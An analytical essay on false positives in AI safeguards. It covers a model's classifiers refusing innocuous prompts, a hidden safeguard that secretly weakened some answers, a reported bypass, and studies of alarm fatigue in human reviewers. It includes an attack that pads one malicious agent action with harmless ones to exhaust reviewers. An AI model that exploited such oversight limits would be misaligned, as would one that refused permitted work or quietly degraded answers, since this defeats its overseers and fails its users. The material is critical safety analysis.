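*It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) collected some users' complaints a day after Fable 5 launched. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that almost every session on his account switched to Opus 4.8 at the first message, even when that message was only "hello!". Another user couldn't get help editing a résumé for a job in application security. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz wrote that Fable 5 treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade on the Wednesday after launch but got a normal answer by the time the article appeared.

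Reports like these show that a kind of error happens, but not how often or why. The greeting alone can't explain Famulare's fallbacks, because then everyone who said hello would have had the same problem. Something else about his account or setup presumably contributed, although he said the model had not yet read any files or used any tools.

The harm from a false alarm depended on how people reached the model. Anthropic's own apps automatically switched flagged requests to Opus 4.8. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the API, through which other companies' software calls the model, refused flagged requests unless developers had set up the fallback themselves. A false alarm could therefore give a chat user a somewhat weaker answer but stop another company's program altogether.

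### Sessions, queries and traffic

Anthropic reported in its launch post that the classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This figure covers all the visible classifiers together and counts a session once, however many of its requests they flagged. Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem*, which summarises a Fast Company article, attributes to Anthropic a much lower rate, about 0.05% of queries. Anthropic also published an estimate of 0.03% of traffic for a separate safeguard that users couldn't see.

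| Figure | Safeguard | Alarm unit | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | All visible fallback classifiers | Session | Anthropic's launch post |
| About 0.05% | Fallback to Opus 4.8 | Query | Press report, attributed to Anthropic |
| About 0.03% | Hidden limits on help with AI development | Traffic | Anthropic's original system card |

The first two figures could both be right. Every flagged session contains at least one flagged query, so if 5% of sessions and 0.05% of queries were flagged, sessions would have to average at least 100 queries. If only 1% of sessions were flagged, an average of 20 would be enough. Long sessions with a coding agent might reach those numbers, but most chats wouldn't. Or someone may have confused two safeguards, because 0.05% is the share of traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' final jailbreak classifier flagged in its shadow deployment. The session figure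 is safer to use because Anthropic published it directly.

These figures count every time a safeguard triggered, including on real attacks, so none of them is a false positive rate. Claburn asked Anthropic to quantify the refusals and got no immediate answer.

The volume of complaints doesn't help to choose between the figures either. Claburn cites an estimate of 18 to 30 million users worldwide. A 5% rate would affect 900,000 to 1.5 million people if each user opened one session, while a 0.05% rate would affect 9,000 to 15,000 if each sent one query. Even the lower rate could therefore produce many screenshots on social media.

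### The safeguard that users couldn't see

The hidden safeguard applied to requests for help building frontier language models, such as designing the infrastructure to train them. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well. According to the original system card, Anthropic could do this by modifying the prompt, steering the model's internal activations, or applying a small trained adjustment to its weights. Willison (2026), a programmer, quoted the card on his blog and highlighted its statement that these interventions would not be visible to the user.

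Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could have been large. If they accounted for all the flagged requests, the safeguard would have weakened 30% of their answers if they sent 0.1% of all traffic, or 3% if they sent 1%.

The policy lasted about a day. Late on 10 June, after heavy criticism, Anthropic announced that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like the others. A spokesperson apologized, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

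Willison (2026) also quoted Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can have a narrower target and fewer false positives, which allowed Anthropic to release the model sooner.

The argument is that a visible fallback notice shows an attacker that an attempt failed, so the attacker can keep rewording the request until the notice disappears. To block those reworded requests, the operator has to flag more of the harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. Without a notice, the attacker may not realise that the answer is worse, or may not know which part of the request to change.

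Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepts this reasoning but still thinks hiding the safeguard was the worse choice. If a safeguard secretly alters 0.03% of answers, people may start to worry about 3% of them and suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looks odd. He would rather have a visible safeguard that triggers ten times as often, because then the worst outcome is an answer from Opus 4.8.

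Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, but the company hasn't published measurements to support it. The revised system card no longer includes an estimate of how much traffic the safeguard affects, so outsiders can't tell how much more traffic the visible version affects than the hidden one did. Users also couldn't have checked whether the hidden version had very few false positives, because a researcher who received a weakened answer by mistake would have had no reason to report a false alarm. Hidden safeguards will therefore tend to generate few specific complaints, whatever their error rate.

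Some critics objected to the policy itself as well as its secrecy. Goldman quotes Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, as saying that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is a pretext for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, feared that it would slow research applying AI to diseases such as cancer.

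Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the safeguard would affect only a small percentage of users, but he was concerned for the few who work to spread and understand AI. Making the safeguard visible addresses the complaint about secrecy, but not the one about who gets to use the model. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

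### Benchmarks that measured two models

The visible fallbacks meant that outside testers could no longer be sure which model they were scoring. In *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the newsletter The Batch describes how several of them coped. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. It included the substitute answers in Fable 5's score, which was still the highest in the index.

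Vals AI, another testing company, published scores with and without the fallback. Counting refusals as failures lowered the score on its overall index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from 2nd place to 94th. The 37.6-point difference comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the test, compared with a rate of under 5% for ordinary sessions. Cunningham and colleagues' 2025 classifier had also done badly on GPQA.

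On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the testers reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, sometimes switching models midway. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The flagged tasks were largely scientific and may have been harder for any model, so the gap doesn't show how much the safeguards lowered the pass rate. Fable 5's combined score was 22.0%, below the 24.0% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

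The ARC Prize Foundation didn't run its verified tests. It objected to another safeguard, Anthropic's rule of keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days, which would have exposed the foundation's private questions. Anthropic had introduced the rule partly to help find false positives.

A cleaner measurement came in September with the next version. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that Anthropic listed Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in the same table. The two share the same weights, so a gap between their scores isn't due to the underlying model. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, Fable scored 5.1 points lower. paddo reports that Anthropic attributed this to cyber safeguards firing on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

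### A bypass and a wider margin

Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

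Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor. All the other models Anthropic tested, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Even so, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic warned that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say by how much.

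According to the post, Fable 5 flagged so many harmless requests because Anthropic gave it a much larger "safety margin" than any earlier model. The margin consists of probably benign requests, close to harmful ones, that Anthropic deliberately blocks. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier then reaches only requests in the margin. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon technique reached only those requests.

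With a margin of this kind, people can disagree about what counts as an error. If a user asks a harmless question and gets a weaker model, that is a false alarm, even if the classifier did exactly what Anthropic trained it to do. The Amazon bypass was a miss under the classifier's rules, but arguably not in terms of harm. Operators who publish error rates need to say which standard they use.

Programmers soon noticed the stricter classifier. Rentier Digital, a personal blog, reports that Fable 5 scored 86.2 on debugging in BridgeBench, a set of coding tests, before the suspension and 25.9 after its return. Nine of the 12 debugging tasks were rerouted to Opus 4.8 partway through, and the testers scored those as zero. A plain average with nine zeros could not exceed 25, so the score must be calculated in some other way. Twelve tasks are too few to estimate reliably how often rerouting happens,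 but most of the drop clearly came from rerouting rather than a weaker model.

it-daily's *False Positives* says that people working in the programming languages C, C++ and Rust seemed to be particularly affected, and that words such as "unsafe" and "hook" could trigger a block or a fallback. In Rust, "unsafe" is an ordinary keyword for code whose memory safety the compiler can't fully check.

Anthropic heard about these false alarms because they disrupted people's work, but it learned of the bypass only because researchers had looked for one. Someone who extracts dangerous help has no reason to complain, so an operator who judges a classifier by complaints will see that loosening it reduces false alarms but miss most of the misuse this allows. Anthropic opened a reporting programme on HackerOne, a platform for security researchers, to collect more bypasses.

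### Fewer biology fallbacks

Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions on Fable 5 at launch, then loosened the safeguard on 6 August. It rewrote the rules that separate permitted from restricted biology, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's testing. Users should now get answers about lab results, symptoms and school biology, and health professionals should get more help with clinical work.

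Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted, and requests in these fields went to Claude Opus 5, which had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, quotes one observer's joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Anthropic acknowledged that the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

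The 85% is a relative change, so it could mean a fall from 2% of sessions to 0.3% or from 0.2% to 0.03%. It also combines two kinds of change. Anthropic describes the classifier as better at telling benign from dual-use questions, which would be an improvement in the score. But Anthropic also moved the boundary to let more requests through, which could also let more attacks through.

Figures for missed attacks would help separate the two, but the announcement's main text gives none. It says only that the retrained classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. The June update gives a 99% block rate for one technique but no false positive rate. An outsider cannot work out the classifier's new operating point in either case.

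### OpenAI's rerouting of Codex requests

OpenAI had a similar problem four months before Fable 5. After it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, its systems rerouted requests they flagged as possible cyber misuse to a less capable model, GPT-5.2. Some of the rerouted users were doing legitimate work, and they could regain access by verifying their identity through a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

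A cyber classifier is hard to run in a coding product because legitimate security work and debugging can look like an attack, as Fable 5's programmers later found.

### Retuning, fallbacks, identity checks and appeals

Retuning helps everyone whose requests were near the old boundary, and they don't have to do anything. But it can be slow. The biology update arrived more than eight weeks after launch, and nobody could use the model for part of that time.

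A fallback model justifies a lower threshold because it makes each false alarm less disruptive, although it leaves the false alarm rate unchanged. Anthropic used much the same argument to defend its broad classifiers. The fallback works well for many questions. On GPQA Diamond, letting Opus 4.8 answer the refused questions brought the score back above 93%. It helps much less when a drug researcher needs the stronger model or an agent changes models halfway through a task. The weaker model also needs its own safeguards. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

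Identity checks let an operator loosen the rules for particular people, such as biologists and security staff, whose honest work triggers the most false alarms. If the checks keep most attackers out, attacks should also be rarer among verified users, so fewer of their alarms would be real and a higher threshold makes sense.

Anthropic's first plans for biology covered only a small number of researchers from life science organisations. Anthropic has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* invites teams whose legitimate work is affected to apply for adjusted safeguards in biology or cybersecurity. Verification is likely to be hardest for students and independent researchers, who may have no institution to vouch for them. Verification also makes an account more valuable to steal.

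Appeals and bug reports come too late to help with the request that caused them, but they can supply the unusual harmless cases that calibration sets lack. "What is protein?" started working within days of the launch, though it isn't clear whether a complaint prompted the fix. An operator has to check each report before retraining on it, because an attacker can also describe a blocked request as harmless research.

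## Experiments on the people who answer alarms

Many detectors pass suspected attacks to a person, such as a security analyst or the user of a coding agent, who decides whether to stop them. That person is the second stage of a cascade, so the system's sensitivity is the detector's sensitivity multiplied by the person's. If the detector catches 95% of attacks and the person stops half of those, the system stops 47.5%.

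A permission prompt before every command is the extreme case of sensitivity. It flags every command, so catching a harmful one depends entirely on the person reading the prompts. Most of the commands that person sees are harmless, and people who have answered many false alarms may pay less attention to the next alarm. Researchers call this alarm fatigue, or the cry-wolf effect.

### One dangerous command per session

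In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code and published a test of how well people answer permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

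Of the same commands, the testers blocked 143 (13.6%) and auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). The table is calculated from the published counts.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed. Having these testers check everything the classifier allowed would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

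Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop suggests fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If the testers who clicked fastest were the most likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the drop reflects differences between testers. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, since testers early in a session still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

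The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own code, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't distinguish careless people from careful people who slipped once. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it doesn't report how often the classifier or the testers blocked harmless commands in the same sessions, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false positive rate from March came from other traffic and an earlier version of the classifier. These problems can't account for the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%, but the study compares the classifier with people clicking through prompts, not with an engineer carefully checking a change to a production database.

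### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, compared with the 93% it reported in March, and suggests that many of them click by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show whether they do. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them and someone who never reads them approves 100%. A user who approves 97% rejects 30 in 1,000. At least 29 of those are harmless, and the dangerous one may not be among them.

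Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but they can reject a plan because they dislike the design, which has little to do with safety.

Changes in behaviour are better evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether people spend steadily less time on each review while approving just as often, or spend no more time on complicated actions than on simple ones. Avoiding prompts is also evidence. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt gave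 the user too little information, for example by showing a command to run a script but not what the script would do.

### Fewer prompts and better prompts

People did much better in a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Participants with no professional software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and about 6% of the actions the task required.

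This result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 13.6%. Here, seven of 18 prompts deserved a refusal, compared with one in a whole session in Anthropic's study. The prompts described each action in plain language, and the day was too short for anyone to get very tired. The actions were also milder. Most people were happy for the assistant to call the airport, for example, although nobody had asked it to.

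Another 44 people saw only the ten actions that a model had escalated, which included all seven cases of overreach. They blocked 53.9%, so removing harmless prompts did not make people stricter, at least in such a short session. A third group wrote standing rules in advance. They mostly chose "ask me", then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

Giving people more information can help them block unsafe actions, but it can also lead them to block more legitimate ones. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them unsafe. In one case, an agent requested permission to send a file to an approved auditor, but had built the file from raw invoice data that the user had said not to share. With an ordinary prompt, people blocked 45% of the unsafe actions and 8% of the legitimate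 ones. With a summary of the user's original restriction and the combined effect of the agent's steps, they blocked 76% of the unsafe actions and 14% of the legitimate ones. Most of the gain came from the extra information rather than from summarising it. Adding the exact details of the pending action to the ordinary prompt raised the share of unsafe actions blocked to 57%, and adding the user's restriction and a plain chronological log raised it to 67.5%. The study was too small to establish that the summary worked better than the log.

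The median decision took 33 seconds with the summary and 16 with the ordinary prompt, so someone who reviews for six hours a day could answer about 650 prompts with the summary or 1,300 without it. If the queue never emptied and unread requests went ahead, reviewers would stop slightly more unsafe actions per hour with the ordinary prompt. They would catch a smaller share of the unsafe actions they reviewed, but they would get through twice as many requests.

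### Analysts and benign triggers

Analysts in security operations centres, who review alarms from company networks, have faced this problem for decades. In 2013, attackers installed malware on the network of the US retailer Target. A newly bought detector flagged it, and staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The detector could have deleted the file automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that feature off.

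For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and two disagreed. The figure in the title is one lead analyst's estimate, not a measurement. The researchers recruited through managers they could reach, so the answers may not represent the profession.

The interviews are more useful for showing what analysts meant by "false positive", a term that covered both false alarms and benign triggers. A false alarm has no security event behind it. One company's detector reported a database attack every time the company sold a drop table, a piece of furniture, because "drop table" is also a database command. A benign trigger is a correct detection of something harmless in its setting. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java fires correctly at a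 company that runs old Java for business reasons. Alahmadi and colleagues attribute most of the 99% to benign triggers. This may also help explain why analysts in an earlier interview study, *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019), did not see false positives as a major problem.

Both kinds count towards a false positive rate and take up an analyst's time, but they need different remedies. A better-written rule can remove the furniture alarms. Raising a threshold does little about benign triggers, because the event matches the rule as well as a real attack would. The detector needs information about the company, such as which machines are supposed to run old software. Auto mode's blocks on pushes to a company's own repositories are also benign triggers, so listing trusted repositories helps.

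Alerts linked to true attacks can be extremely rare. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 115 million alerts from one security operations centre over four years, or nearly 80,000 a day. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites a measurement at a large centre where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

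### Testing the cry-wolf effect

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested whether false alarms make people worse at recognising real ones. Each of the 51 participants, recruited at a university, judged 50 alarms about logins from two distant cities. The share of false alarms was 50% for one group and 86% for the other.

| Median result | 50% false | 86% false |
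|---|---|---|
| Real alarms escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Minutes to finish | 13.4 | 18.8 |

Most of the large fall in precision is again due to the base-rate effect. If the second group had judged each alarm exactly as well as the first, its precision would have been about 39%, because 7 of its 50 alarms were real, instead of 25. Both groups made the right decision about three-quarters of the time. The clearest effect was that the second group took over a third longer to judge each alarm.

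Mean sensitivity fell from 78% to 69%. The drop was not statistically significant, but with seven real alarms per person, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Layman and Roden note that an earlier phishing-email experiment by Sawyer and Hancock found a drop in detection, but only when 99% of the messages were harmless. For most AI monitors, the harmless share would be at least that high.

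Layman and Roden summarise older experiments in which people who were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time responded to about that share of its alarms. If the same pattern held for the chatbot detector with under 2% precision, people would ignore about 98% of its alarms, including real ones. However, those experiments didn't test precision that low, and people who can check an alarm tend to do so instead of guessing. When they can't check, they tend towards responding to every alarm or ignoring them all.

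*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed 1.27 million reminders shown to 112 primary care clinicians during real work, without random assignment. With each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. These results fit overload within a visit better than clinicians becoming less responsive over time. But the researchers couldn't tell which reminders should have been accepted, so the results don't measure sensitivity.

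Researchers filmed 38 nurses for 551 hours in a children's hospital. *Study*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 50 of 11,745 bedside alarms required action and the median response took 10.4 minutes. According to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, responses slowed by 15% with each hour of a shift, but nurses responded to alarms for potentially lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes. The nurses had evidently learned which alarms could wait, and a detector can support that judgment by ranking its alarms.

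### How review capacity limits sensitivity

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the limit on human review as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

If reviewers have V items to review, each needing L time, and C time in total, they must skip or rush some items once V × L exceeds C.

In this example, which uses the three invented operating points from the first section's table, 10 of 100,000 messages a day are attacks. Reviewers can examine 500 randomly chosen alarms a day and never make a mistake.

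| Threshold | Detector's sensitivity | Alarms per day | Share examined | System sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95% | 3,009 | 17% | 16% |
| 0.90 | 80% | 508 | 98% | 79% |
| 0.99 | 60% | 56 | 100% | 60% |

The detector is most sensitive at a threshold of 0.50, but the system as a whole catches by far the fewest attacks there because reviewers pick alarms at random. If they started with the highest scores, they would examine nearly the same 500 alarms at 0.50 as at 0.90 and catch about as many attacks. Ranking doesn't help if the extra alarms make reviewers rush or stop reading, or if they must answer every prompt before an agent can continue.

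The threshold also affects how hard each decision is. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested 801 untrained people on pairs of faces that commercial software had wrongly matched. People accepted 8.5% of the wrong matches that only a lenient threshold lets through, but 21% of those that also pass a strict one, because those pairs look more alike. The strict threshold cuts the software's errors a hundredfold, so roughly 40 times fewer wrong matches get past both software and reviewers, even though the reviewers do worse. But an operator who measured reviewers at a lenient threshold and assumed the same skill at a strict one would overestimate their accuracy.

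### The turning point

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the point at which more alarms begin to make an AI agent less safe. A guard scored 125 agent actions and escalated the riskier ones to a reviewer who tires. After ℓ reviews, the chance that the reviewer judges correctly is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity C of 25, the reviewer is 100% accurate for the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of accuracy with each additional review until accuracy reaches 20%. The safest policy escalated 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was escalated. With a capacity of 50, the safest escalation rate rose to 72%.

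An attacker can exploit the same weakness by surrounding one malicious action with harmless ones. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, adding 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. The reviewer stayed reliable until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions when the guard escalated only 26% of routine actions.

Turan says the turning point follows from the assumed fatigue curve and isn't a finding about people. The curve also doesn't match the behavior of Anthropic's testers, who missed most dangerous commands from the start. *Queue & AI* (2026) reaches a related theoretical conclusion, using a queueing model in which reviewers with a long backlog let more AI output through unchecked.

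None of these studies measures the turning point for AI monitoring with real people. Anthropic's testers got worse over a session, but every command raised a prompt, so the study doesn't show what a higher threshold would have done. Yan compared 18 prompts with 10 and found no benefit from the smaller number. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which sending people only selected cases improved detection by about 15% over reviewing everything, at a 1% false positive rate. That result suggests a turning point somewhere between the two policies but doesn't locate it.

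An operator could find it by running one detector at several thresholds, assigning reviewers to them at random, and counting how many planted attacks the whole system stops over weeks of ordinary work. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a similar test for security centres, which injects synthetic attacks under a noisier and a quieter alarm setting. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known errors among agents' approval requests and capping each reviewer's load. Planted attacks would make real alarms less rare, which may keep reviewers alert, so the test could overstate how well they do without planted attacks.
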